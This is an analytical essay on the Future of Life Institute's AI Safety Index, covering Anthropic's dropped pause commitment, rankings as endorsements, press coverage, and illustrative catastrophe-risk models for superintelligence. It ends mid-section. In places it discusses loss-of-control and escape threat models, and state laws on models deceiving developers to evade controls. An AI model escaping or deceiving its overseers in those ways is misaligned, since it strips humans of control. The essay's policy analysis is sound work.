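FLI's panel and Anthropic largely agree about the underlying problem. The panel objects that companies can all lower their standards together if each relaxes its rules whenever competitors do, while Anthropic objects that a company that stops alone may simply fall behind. They disagree about whether a pause by one leading developer would persuade anyone else to stop. If it would, Anthropic has given up a valuable means of influence. Otherwise, keeping the promise could remove a relatively careful company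 from the frontier without slowing the others much.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund see some merit in both positions. They think a pause would have been a credible warning and might have prompted others to act. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would stop. A footnote in the old policy would have let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing the same danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The old promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have triggered a very costly pause.

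On balance, Williams and Freund prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it would not keep. They point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards and that it introduced regular reports on the overall risk from its models. But the reports rely mostly on Anthropic's judgement of itself, and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, however, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe that it broke its commitments.

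Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse. Meta and Google DeepMind both issued new frameworks in April 2026, within two months of the change. The timing is consistent with their worry, but the companies face the same competition and may have reached the same conclusion separately. OpenAI's current framework dates from April 2025, so OpenAI had made its requirements depend on competitors well before Anthropic's rewrite.

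In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive expressed support for a pause. None offered to stop first, and FLI noted that they all want several companies in several countries to stop at the same time, under terms that everyone can verify.

The retreat does not prove that grading had no effect, because the companies might have gone further without it. But FLI's grades did little to penalise the change. The table shows the four companies' grades for their safety frameworks:

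| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | C | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | D- | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D- | D+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | F | D+ | D+ | C- |

Anthropic's framework grade rose in the same edition in which reviewers criticised the company for abandoning its pause commitment. They credited it with the most detailed framework of the nine, including its definitions, threat analysis and plans for outside review. Those are real strengths, and because the whole domain gets a single grade, they can outweigh the loss of the pause commitment. In 2024 FLI gave conditional pauses their own indicator, but the current index has only four broad indicators for frameworks. Anthropic's overall score fell by 0.01 between the editions before and after it dropped the commitment.

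## When the top rank works as an endorsement

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026 and still came first in FLI's July index. It can truthfully tell customers, recruits and investors that independent experts ranked it above eight other companies on safety. Some people who want a halt to frontier development fear that first place helps Anthropic more than its C+ grade hurts it. On this view, grading the industry makes its leader look legitimate, and the grader lends its credibility to a company it considers inadequate.

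### From first place to "safest"

A company that ranks "first with a C+" can become known as "the safest company" without anyone lying. A journalist with room for one fact in a headline reports who came first. A reader remembers the company's name but not its grade. The company or an admirer then repeats the short version to someone who has never seen the index.

Whether readers remember the letter grade probably depends on what they have to decide. A hospital choosing between AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI can use the ranking, but it has little use for the C+ because it will buy from one of them anyway. An engineer with offers from both companies is in the same position. The grade matters more to people who can turn down every company, such as an engineer who could also work at a university, or a legislator deciding whether the industry needs a law. The same result can therefore alarm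 them while reassuring people who are only choosing between companies.

Calling a company "safest" also overstates what the graders found. FLI grades companies largely on practices they disclose, and a company with better practices may still cause more harm if its models are more capable or more widely used. Customers may also apply the word to a product. eWeek advised its business readers against this, saying the index is more useful for judging a supplier's governance than for ranking products.

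People can also take "safest" to mean "safe". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives" and still fall short of what the situation requires. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks good if careful management can solve the safety problem, but that things look grim for everyone if the problem is much harder than that.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has its own reasons to draw attention to the leaders. The first key finding in its July report is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind "stay on top". In December 2025, Cumming ended a headline about companies falling short with the words "as Top Performers Widen the Gap". The *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) invited each company to "showcase" more of its practices to the reviewers.

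It is hard to use a scorecard to make companies compete without endorsing the winner. A company will work for first place only if other people think better of whoever gets it. Critics of scorecards don't want Anthropic to have that prestige, but it is also what gives OpenAI a reason to catch up.

### How the press reported the July 2026 grades

Five headlines on FLI's July index suggest that the press does not usually report the rank without the grade, though they are not a representative sample.

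Of the five headlines, only MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* led with Anthropic's place, and the full headline added that no company earned above a C+. Two others led with the failure of the whole field. These were *Empresas de IA no cumplen con estándares de seguridad, advierte informe* (2026) ("AI companies do not meet safety standards, report warns"), in the Paraguayan newspaper La Nación, and eWeek's "No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index". Axios led with the companies' retreat from their safety pledges and did not name a winner. The fifth headline put "safest" in quotation marks and attacked it.

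The articles were sometimes more favorable to the leader than the headlines. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East opened by reporting that Anthropic had "eclipsed its competitors". Further down, it quoted FLI reviewer Stuart Russell as saying that companies were now planning to release systems even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe. A reader who stopped after the first paragraph would have had a much better opinion of Anthropic than one who read Russell's comment.

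The same article also swapped DeepSeek and Z.ai, listing DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth. This put a company with an F above two that had passed. Readers who rely on second-hand reports may not even get the correct ranking.

Coverage of the December 2025 edition varied just as much. On the investor news site Stocktwits, Jain (2025) began with Anthropic and OpenAI at the top of the list, although the summary above the article mentioned the index's call for a fundamental rethink of AI safety. Two days later, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) led with the very low grades of Meta, DeepSeek and xAI, starting in the headline.

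The press has therefore treated first place as praise less than the legitimation argument predicts. FLI's use of school grades is probably part of the reason, since almost every reader knows that a C+ is mediocre, whereas a headline writer would need a sentence to explain why a score of 2.66 is poor.

### The "safest" company and the Minab strike

The fifth headline was *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, by the journalist Krishan (2026). The article is about a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which killed around 120 children on the first day of the war. The Washington Post had reported a possible link between the strike and Anthropic's model Claude, which the US military was using.

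Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know how the military had used the system. He said such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human made the final decision. Anthropic's limits on military use prohibit fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, but not AI that helps people choose targets. Sabina Nong, who led evidence collection for FLI's index, told Krishan that the limits cover types of use rather than outcomes, so even a deadly mistake by Claude might not breach them.

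None of this establishes that Claude contributed to the strike. Anthropic had also lost a contract for refusing the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models. But the case shows what can happen when people take "safest" as a promise about results. Krishan's article was written to challenge that label, but its opening sentence strengthened it by describing Anthropic as the safest AI company in the world "according to independent experts". Those experts had given the company a C+ and called its military work "questionable".

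The strike could have affected only a small part of Anthropic's score. Military use is one of nine indicators in the current harms domain, where Anthropic got a B-. Suppose the reviewers had considered the reported link so serious that they all gave Anthropic an F in that domain. A B- stands for at least 2.7 points, so its overall score would have been at most:

2.66 − 2.7/6 = 2.21

Anthropic would have come second with a C, just behind OpenAI's score of 2.28. Even in this extreme case, a supporter could have described Anthropic as one of the two safest companies.

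Krishan also used the ranking in a way that helps the graders' case, asking what about the rest of the class if the best student is in this position. First place strengthens the criticism of the industry here, because a fault in the leader suggests that the companies below it are no better. This works only if the ranking is roughly right. With an unranked list of nine inadequate companies, each could suggest that the problem lay with the other eight.

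### Do companies advertise their grades?

No clear case has surfaced of an AI company using one of these grades in its advertising, recruitment or investor material, or of a government using one to choose a supplier. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because sales presentations and job interviews leave few public records, and a grade deep in a long document could go unnoticed. Still, if first place were a powerful selling point, Anthropic would have had good reason to display it prominently.

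Anthropic prominently displays its own description of itself. On its home page, it calls itself an AI safety and research company and promises research and products that "put safety at the frontier". It also mentions safety on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies file before selling shares to the public. The company tells investors there that its legal structure fits its commitment to AI safety and describes the trust that can elect a majority of its board, but it cites no outside grade.

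Anthropic may not advertise its first place because a competitor or journalist could then look up the grade, which was a C+. The company has also argued that safety should not be a selling point. On the web page for Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report*, its president, Daniela Amodei, writes that building AI safely is a necessary step, not "a competitive differentiator." Anthropic's supporters can mention the rank more freely, since nobody expects them to include the grade.

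Government purchasing offers even less support for the idea that high grades help companies sell AI. In the best-known dispute between an AI company and a government customer, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to impose fewer restrictions. eWeek told corporate buyers to ask suppliers for current test results, incident procedures and an explanation of any weakened safety commitments. A buyer who followed that advice would use the index to decide what to ask suppliers, rather than simply choosing the top-ranked company.

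### Safetywashing and the largest risks

In its July report, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) itself raised the problem of safetywashing, which means presenting a product or company as safer than its conduct warrants. It said one reviewer objected that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly. FLI added that companies could therefore be accused of promoting their products "as safer than alternatives" when the differences on the largest risks are marginal.

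The criticism was aimed at the companies' claims, but it applies to FLI's ranking too. A published score of 2.66 against 2.28 looks like a clear difference in safety. Splitting the gap by domain shows where it comes from:

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | B (3.0) | C (2.0) | 1.0 |
| Current harms | B- (2.7) | C (2.0) | 0.7 |
| Information sharing | B+ (3.3) | B- (2.7) | 0.6 |
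| Safety frameworks | B- (2.7) | C+ (2.3) | 0.4 |
| Risk assessment | C+ (2.3) | C+ (2.3) | 0 |
| Existential safety | D+ (1.3) | D+ (1.3) | 0 |

The differences add up to 2.7 points, or 0.45 after dividing by six, which is close to the published gap of 0.38, allowing for rounding. Most of Anthropic's lead comes from governance, current harms and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same letter grade in existential safety and risk assessment, though OpenAI was slightly ahead in risk assessment.

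For someone worried about losing control of AI, FLI's word "marginal" therefore fairly describes the gap between the top two, except on safety frameworks, which also deal with catastrophic risks and where Anthropic did better. The criticism that the companies differ only in their marketing fits less well further down the table. xAI got an F for existential safety and had no meaningful safety team that FLI could find.

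Several people connected with the index have publicly rejected the idea that first place makes Anthropic safe. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signatories include Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI; Anthony Aguirre, its president; and David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers who graded Anthropic in July. Holly Elmore, who opposes all the developers, also signed.

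The Center for AI Safety, which runs some of the benchmarks FLI uses, led the campaign. It announced the statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) on 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The statement had over 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

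Signing the statement is consistent with ranking Anthropic first, because a company can be the best of nine and still not be safe. But signing gives Anthropic a reason to question Krueger's neutrality in a future edition. The July results would make that complaint hard to support, since a panel prejudiced against Anthropic would be unlikely to rank it first. The signatories also include people with business interests, such as a co-founder of xAI who now runs another AI company and a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts open models.

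The statement never mentions FLI's grades. Its organisers could have quoted Anthropic's C+, or its D+ for existential safety, but they would then have had to admit that no other company scored higher. Anthropic's critics and its marketing department may both avoid the index because part of the result helps the other side.

### Three earlier rankings

Other industries have more experience of ratings that improved a company's reputation and later embarrassed the people who issued them.

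BP belonged to the Dow Jones Sustainability World Index when the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for it in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded on 20 April 2010. The explosion killed 11 workers and caused an enormous oil spill. The Swiss investment firm SAM chose the index's members by assessing large companies' economic, environmental and social practices, relying heavily on a questionnaire. It picked roughly the top tenth of each industry, so an oil company only had to outscore most other oil companies. Fund managers used the index to choose investments, and BP's membership brought it money from people who wanted to invest responsibly.

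The index's managers removed BP at the end of May, about six weeks after the explosion and too late to warn anyone. There had been earlier signs of trouble, including a 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery that killed 15 workers. Critics of sustainability ratings have used BP's membership against them ever since. FLI runs a similar risk if the company it ranks first causes a disaster, although it can at least point to the C+ it gave that company. The Dow Jones index only included or excluded companies, so its managers had no low grade to point to.

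In 2020 the campaign group Fashion Revolution scored 250 large fashion brands on how much they published about their suppliers, policies and effects on workers and the environment. H&M came first with 73%, against an average of 23%, and publicised the result. Critics objected that a company selling huge quantities of cheap clothes was using a score for openness to gain a reputation for ethics. Fashion Revolution had stressed that its Fashion Transparency Index measured disclosure and did not show how ethical or sustainable a brand was.

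That warning was accurate, but shoppers who heard only that H&M had won would not have seen it. AI scorecards have the same problem, especially SaferAI's, which covers only published frameworks. Disclosure is useful in both industries because it gives campaigners factory lists to check and researchers safety tests to check. But someone has to check them, and a ranking can make the public think this has already happened.

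The Tobacco Transformation Index raises the question of who funds a ranking. Since 2020 it has ranked 15 of the largest tobacco companies by their progress in moving from cigarettes to less harmful products. It was commissioned by the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, to which Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, had pledged nearly $1 billion over 12 years. In the first edition, Philip Morris International came second, behind Swedish Match, which it later bought.

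The World Health Organization had already told governments in 2017 not to work with the foundation. Tobacco-control researchers attacked the index as a way for cigarette companies to present themselves as part of the solution. The ranking may have measured real differences, since some tobacco companies sold more of the less harmful products than others did. But readers had no good way to tell whether it reflected those differences or the interests of the company that paid for the work. Because the index measured "transformation", it also gave companies credit for moving away from cigarettes while they still sold billions of them.

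No AI developer is known to fund FLI's index or SaferAI's ratings in this way. The field is small, however, and the same people sometimes fund both raters and developers. Jaan Tallinn, one of SaferAI's main funders, also co-founded FLI and led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. There is no evidence that this has affected a grade, and Anthropic received only a C+ from FLI and 34% from SaferAI. SaferAI has a more direct conflict of interest with G42, which it helped with its safety framework.

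### What companies would say without the graders

Defenders of scorecards can reply that companies would advertise their safety anyway. Anthropic had a reputation for caution before FLI published its first index, and it would keep much of that reputation if FLI stopped publishing it. The public would then have to rely more on what the company says about itself.

Anthropic already publishes an assessment of this kind, the *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which reviews the company's own progress on five goals, beginning with solving the technical problems of AI safety. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she would not expect anyone to take this progress "on faith", and promises concrete proof. The trust that helps oversee Anthropic adds a closing commentary. This is more than many companies offer, but Anthropic chose the goals, the evidence and the definition of success. Readers of a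 report like that would not learn how the company compares with OpenAI, or that outside experts gave it a D+ for existential safety.

Outside scrutiny can also reveal facts that a company would rather leave out. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* mentioned a Financial Times report that the UK's AI Security Institute had not received access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The British government replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic. FLI has an indicator for outside testing before release, so its reviewers can weigh such a case against the company's claims and compare it with what competitors did.

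Much of the press criticism of Anthropic in July came from the index. Axios built its article on FLI's finding that four companies had weakened their pause commitments, and Krishan interviewed FLI's staff about the same change. Without the index, a journalist would have had to compare several versions of four companies' frameworks to write that story. FLI may therefore be the source for both the claim that "Anthropic ranks first" and the claim that "Anthropic broke its promise."

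If sceptical nonprofits stopped publishing scorecards, somebody less sceptical could take over, because customers and investors want comparisons. The tobacco industry's example suggests that companies are willing to pay for a ranking they expect to do well in.

An experiment on greenwashing, the environmental counterpart of safetywashing, supports part of this reply. In *How Sustainability Ratings Might Deter "Greenwashing"* (2011), Béatrice Parguel, Florence Benoît-Moreau and Fabrice Larceneux studied how consumers respond when a company promotes its own social responsibility and an independent rating is available. A poor rating made consumers think worse of the brand because it made them less likely to believe that the company was acting out of conviction.

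Parguel and her co-authors concluded that independent ratings could discourage greenwashing, because a company that boasts and then gets a poor rating may damage itself. They also expected ratings to encourage companies whose claims were true. For AI, this suggests that an F would hurt xAI or Mistral more if either began to advertise its safety.

The result is harder to apply to Anthropic, because its C+ can be read either as a poor rating or as the best one any company received. People might react to the grade as the consumers did to a poor rating, but respond more favorably if they see only "ranked first". The consumers in the experiment also saw the company's claims and the rating together, whereas a company can usually keep a bad grade off its own website.

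Evidence from the stock market is more favourable to the critics. Thomas Lyon and Jay Shimshack's *Environmental Disclosure* (2015) examined share prices after Newsweek ranked the 500 largest US companies by environmental performance in 2009. Over the following days, the top 100 companies earned returns 0.6% to 1.0% higher than the other 400, after adjusting for general movements in the market. Investors seem to have rewarded companies for ranking highly.

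Now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, an effect of that size would be worth a lot of money. On its initial valuation of $1.5 trillion:

0.6% × $1.5 trillion = $9 billion

1.0% × $1.5 trillion = $15 billion

These figures only illustrate the scale. Newsweek's first ranking gave investors new information, while Anthropic has led FLI's index since 2024, so another first place would not surprise them. Losing first place might move the price more. Investors in AI companies may also care much less about safety than about revenue, or even see caution as a cost. But if first place did raise the share price, Anthropic could raise money more cheaply, and it would spend much of that money building more capable models. A grader who wants frontier development to stop would then have helped fund it.

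Parguel and her co-authors studied consumers' opinions of a brand after they saw a rating, and Lyon and Shimshack studied investors' trades after a ranking, so neither study can settle whether a C+ damages Anthropic more than first place helps it. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by dividing engineers or voters into four groups and showing them only Anthropic's rank, only its grade, both or neither. They could then ask whether participants would work for the company or support a law to restrain it. If the people who saw both trusted Anthropic more than those who saw neither, the critics would have their first direct evidence that FLI's index works as an endorsement.

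## What relative grades are worth if no developer can control superintelligence

Ranking first on a safety scorecard may help Anthropic attract investors and engineers. Someone who wants frontier development to stop might accept that effect if Anthropic were much less likely than its rivals to cause a catastrophe. How much that difference matters depends on whether any company could cause a catastrophe or only the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task.

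Two simple models show how widely the answers can differ. In both, the most careful of five companies has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds superintelligence, and each of the others has a 50% chance. These percentages are only illustrations, since nobody can measure the chance that a company will lose control of a system it has not built.

### If only the first builder matters

In the first model, the company that builds superintelligence first settles the outcome for everyone. If it keeps control, nobody else can cause a catastrophe afterwards. If it loses control, nobody gets a second try. The total risk is the average of the five companies' risks, weighted by each company's chance of being first. If all five are equally likely to be first, it is:

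0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 50% = 48%

Now suppose that money and talent flow to the careful company and triple its chance of being first to 60%:

0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 50% = 44%

Backing the leader has lowered the risk by four percentage points, which is a lot if the catastrophe is human extinction. The gain is the 40-point rise in the leader's chance multiplied by the 10-point gap between its risk and everyone else's. If the gap were one point, the same support would lower the risk by only 0.4 points.

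The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) grades are little help in judging how much riskier one developer is than another. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a D+ for existential safety, so on that domain alone a supporter gains nothing by helping Anthropic overtake OpenAI. Helping it overtake xAI, which got an F, might do more good, but nobody knows how many percentage points of risk separate a D+ from an F. One reviewer on FLI's July panel called Anthropic's plan for limiting the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate", which is consistent with either a large difference in risk or a tiny one.

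Putting pressure on every company can work at least as well in this model. If a scorecard led all five to cut their risk by five percentage points, the total would fall from 48% to 43%, even if each company's chance of being first stayed the same. A permanent halt would remove the risk altogether, so an effort that gave a halt even a one-in-twelve chance would lower the total from 48% to 44%, as much as tripling the leader's chance of being first.

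### If any company can cause the catastrophe

In the second model, all five companies eventually build superintelligence, and one company's success gives no protection against another's failure. People survive only if all five keep control. The total risk is one minus the product of the five survival chances:

1 − (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 96.25%

If the careful company were as risky as the others, the total would be 96.9%. All its extra care therefore lowers the risk by about 0.6 points, and helping it to be first makes no difference at all. If every company had a risk of 10%, the total would be:

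1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 41%

That is a huge improvement, but the risk is still far too high. For the total risk to be at most 10%, each of the five companies would need a risk of about 2.1% or less.

The research organisation FAR.AI takes a similar view of misuse in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". The leaderboard ranks frontier models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get their help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Attackers can choose whichever model is easiest to exploit, so strong safeguards at one company do little to stop them. Similarly, one company's safeguards would do little to prevent loss of control if several companies had systems capable of escaping.

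The table compares several changes in the two models. Unless a row says otherwise, each company has an equal chance of being first.

| Change | Only the first builder matters | Any company can cause the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 96.25% |
| The careful company's chance of being first rises to 60% | 44% | 96.25% |
| Every company cuts its risk by five points | 43% | 94.05% |
| The careful company becomes perfectly safe | 40% | 93.75% |
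| The careful company stops and the others continue | 50% | 93.75% |
| Every company cuts its risk to 10% | 10% | 40.95% |
| All five stop permanently | 0% | 0% |

Someone who believes the second model has little reason to back a leader. Small improvements at every company don't help much either, so a scorecard would have to produce very large ones, including at the companies that care least about their grades. So far xAI has responded to low grades by doing less. A halt looks much better. A one-in-twelve chance of a permanent halt would lower the risk from 96.25% to about 88%, while making the leader perfectly safe would lower it only to 93.75%.

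Both models leave out important effects. For example, a leader with more money may build superintelligence sooner, and its rivals may hurry to keep up. If this haste raised every company's risk by more than four points, it would outweigh the benefit of backing the leader in the first model. FLI's reviewers already describe Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems develop better AI systems with less and less human help.

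The second model also treats the companies' failures as independent, like five separate coin tosses. But the companies use similar methods and may all depend on solving the same scientific problem. If five companies with a 50% risk each always failed or succeeded together, the total risk would be 50% instead of 96.9%. The number of companies and which one went first would then hardly matter.

The models also leave out a careful company's influence on its rivals, which Carlsmith hopes for, and on legislators, which Elmore fears. Either effect could easily outweigh a four-point gain.

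### If control is impossible for everyone

In the models, every company still has a fair chance of keeping control. A strict pessimist would put the risk of losing control at 100% for any company that builds superintelligence. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) describes systems that could work hundreds of times faster than people and combine into groups larger and more effective than any human group. If nobody can control such a system, its builder's rank in a safety index makes no difference.

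If no developer can control superintelligence, companies can differ only in how likely they are to build it. The 40% and 50% in the models would then stand for each company's chance of building it. A useful grade would show whether a company is likely to stop, warn governments or support a law that stops everyone.

The grades in FLI's existential safety domain help surprisingly little here, because the three leaders stand out only for their research and their support for outside researchers. A strict pessimist thinks this research cannot make superintelligence controllable, so has little reason to care about the difference between Anthropic's D+ and xAI's F. The research would still help if it produced evidence alarming enough to persuade governments to act.

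Some less prominent indicators are more useful to a pessimist. One is whether a company reports serious incidents to governments, which can't respond to warning signs they never hear about. OpenAI told FLI that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body. Anthropic has published procedures for reporting incidents to the authorities under California and EU law. State laws narrow this difference, since California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and New York within 72 hours. Both states count some cases of a model deceiving its developers to get around their controls as reportable incidents.

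Lobbying matters too, because a halt would almost certainly need legislation. FLI's reviewers viewed Anthropic's policy engagement as generally positive. They criticised OpenAI for opposing California's law and for changing its position on Illinois legislation within a month. For someone comparing the two companies who wants a halt, this difference matters more than their scores on tests of harmful requests. But it only justifies preferring Anthropic's lobbying, not wanting Anthropic to build superintelligence.

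### What the camps say about grading

People's views of a company are a poor guide to their views of scorecards. Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic rests on what the company can do, and someone could accept it whether they think scorecards are useful or pointless. Elmore's case against Anthropic is also compatible with a scorecard that fails every company. Fewer public arguments address grading itself, and many come from discussions of AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman's one-person scorecard.

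People worried about AI are often accused of favouring Anthropic because their friends work there. One reader thought there was some truth in this, because many of them could not explain in any detail how Anthropic differed from OpenAI. The reader argued that a scorecard would give them concrete differences to point to and help them decide which company to press on which issue. It could also show some of Anthropic's supporters that the differences are smaller than they thought.

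Another reader hoped that people would use the site only to compare companies. A company could come first and still pose a risk that reasonable people would find unacceptable. On this reading, the scores show how responsibly a company is building advanced AI, given that it is going to build it, but not whether any company should. A pessimist can therefore accept the scores without supporting the development of advanced AI.

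Stein-Perlman wants accuracy to come before advocacy. When a critic of the companies praised AI Lab Watch as a rare example of public criticism, Stein-Perlman preferred to call the work evaluation, arguing that evaluators should notice what companies do well and that criticism is not automatically good. Accuracy is also practical, because a company that gets no credit for a real precaution has less reason to take another, and a single unfair grade gives it an excuse to dismiss its other grades.

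The critic agreed about accuracy in principle but thought the companies faced less criticism than they should, because many people qualified to judge them hope to work for one and others depend on funders friendly to the companies. The critic also suggested that AI Lab Watch had been popular with senior safety researchers partly because it did not threaten the companies' interests, least of all those of Anthropic, which had the highest score. That could be true even if Stein-Perlman's scores were perfectly accurate, and it would explain why a detailed comparison is received more warmly than an argument that nobody should be building these systems.

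Someone from the Center for AI Safety complained that AI Lab Watch was too idiosyncratic to create social pressure. They said it gave too many points for voluntary promises, which companies can easily break, and none for how companies behaved towards legislation. Companies have since weakened several of their voluntary promises, which supports the first of these criticisms.

Among groups that want superintelligence prohibited, FLI has the most developed view of grading, since it runs the best-known index. Its staff use the grades mainly to show that voluntary action is failing. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence collection, told Krishan that corporate self-governance is "in itself inadequate" and that companies will keep taking back their promises. Tegmark said people inside the companies feel trapped in a race and that only binding safety standards for everyone can work. On this view, a bad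 grade is useful even if the company ignores it, because it gives legislators a reason to act.

The evaluators and the prohibitionists disagree most clearly about whether a company should stop alone. FLI's panel insists that companies honour their pause commitments whatever their competitors do. Stein-Perlman thinks a responsible developer should not pause unilaterally, but should speak openly about its situation, including the risks, the pros and cons of its options, and what it would do in different circumstances. Stein-Perlman added that no company had done this.

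A grader has to take a side here by deciding whether to mark down a company that refuses to pause alone. The two models help explain the disagreement. If only the first builder matters, the careful company's departure raises total risk from 48% to 50%, because riskier companies take its place. If any company can cause the catastrophe, its departure lowers the risk from 96.25% to 93.75%. Neither model includes the chance that a pause would persuade others to stop, which is probably the best reason for demanding one.

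Tegmark's comments fit the first model better than the panel's demand does. He told Krishan that a company that stopped on its own would lose business to its competitors. He and the panel can still agree on the aim, because a company that had promised to stop would have a strong interest in a law that made its competitors stop too.

### The Superintelligence Statement

FLI is also asking governments to ban the development of superintelligence, which the leading companies are trying to build. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch of FLI's statement on 22 October 2025. The signatories want the ban to last until there is both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably".

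Stuart Russell, who signed the statement and also grades companies for FLI, says it is not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). He is right about the wording, but how long the prohibition lasted would depend on the science. People can sign it as a temporary delay if they expect researchers to solve the control problem, or as a permanent ban if they think the problem is insoluble.

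The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* would still allow a great deal of AI. Hardin describes its supporters as wanting controllable tools for particular problems in health, energy and education. But the boundary is unclear. Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, while the statement refers to systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all of them. A company could reach the lower threshold well before the higher one, so a chief executive deciding whether to sign would want to know which applied.

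The July 2026 index counts endorsement of the statement among the ten indicators in its information sharing domain. FLI found that six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed it, but that none of those companies' leaders had. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, had signed. FLI found no signatures from the other five companies.

These figures mostly do not show whether a company has endorsed the prohibition, which is what the indicator is supposed to measure. The six signatures from Anthropic's staff show that six employees want a prohibition, possibly against their managers' wishes. Zhang's signature is better evidence of a company's position, but weak evidence that Z.ai would stop. FLI's reviewers called Z.ai's approach of leaving existential safety to the government "complete passivity".

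The indicator cannot have affected the overall grades much. If reviewers gave all ten indicators equal weight, it would count for one tenth of one domain, or one sixtieth of the total. Going from an F to an A on it would then add:

4.0 / 60 = 0.07 points

That could still decide a close case, since OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. But the reviewers do not seem to have given this indicator much weight. Z.ai had its chief executive's signature and answered FLI's survey, but it received a D for information sharing, the same grade as Alibaba and xAI, which had no signature and did not answer the survey. Anthropic received a B+ without a signature from any of its leaders.

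If no developer can control superintelligence, a company's willingness to accept a prohibition is one of the few differences between companies that matters. FLI's indicator of that willingness is therefore most relevant to readers who already accept this premise. It looks most biased to other readers, who can object that it grades companies on whether they agree with FLI, since even a careful company might think a prohibition unworkable.

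### Grading and campaigning at once

Grading companies while campaigning to prohibit their goal is not contradictory. A doctor who wants cigarettes banned can still accurately measure the tar in each brand. Most of the index covers how companies treat their current models and staff, whereas the prohibition concerns a future technology.

FLI makes little effort to separate its grading from its advocacy. In the press release for the December 2025 grades, Cumming mentioned that Zhang and more than 120,000 others had signed the statement, and Tegmark complained that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants". FLI launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026. Its website lists the index next to its proposals for an international AI agreement and for US policy. Axios pointed to FLI's long record of advocacy when it reported the July grades.

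A company could reasonably ask whether FLI wants it to do well. Low grades support FLI's case that voluntary action has failed and that governments must step in. But FLI also has reason to welcome high grades, because they would show that the index works. Tegmark has cited the companies' participation as a sign that it does. Because FLI can present almost any result as a success, readers should be cautious about its interpretation of the grades. They have less reason to doubt the grades themselves, which outside reviewers choose.

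FLI selects the companies, the indicators and the evidence, so it retains considerable influence over what the reviewers see. Its campaigning has not always been careful with evidence. It published a poll with the statement in which only 5% of Americans supported the current unregulated development of AI. Tegmark said in Hardin's article that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, because the 95% could include people who had no opinion or who wanted some regulation without objecting to the race. Tegmark's point would have been better supported by the poll's finding that 64% thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable.

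Readers can guard against similar exaggeration in the index by checking the evidence FLI publishes for every company and indicator, but a legislator is unlikely to have time. One who already opposes AI regulation can dismiss the grades as campaign material, and a company lobbyist can point out that FLI wants the company's main goal made illegal.

FLI's campaigning has not obviously made the companies less willing to cooperate with it. More of them answered its survey in 2026 than in 2024, before the statement existed. xAI stopped answering, but no public explanation links this to the campaign. The companies may still tell FLI less than they would tell a grader with no political aims, and we could not detect this from the number of completed surveys.

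A more neutral grader would need money and staff, which AI Lab Watch lacked. FLI has more than 35 full-time employees, and it probably keeps paying for the index largely because it is concerned about superintelligence.

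## Scorecard designs that press every developer and endorse none

Anthropic comes first in FLI's July 2026 grades because FLI averages the domains, publishes an overall grade and lists the companies from best to worst. FLI could present the same domain grades in other ways that would put more pressure on the top company and give it much less to boast about, but each has a drawback.

### Letting the weakest domain decide

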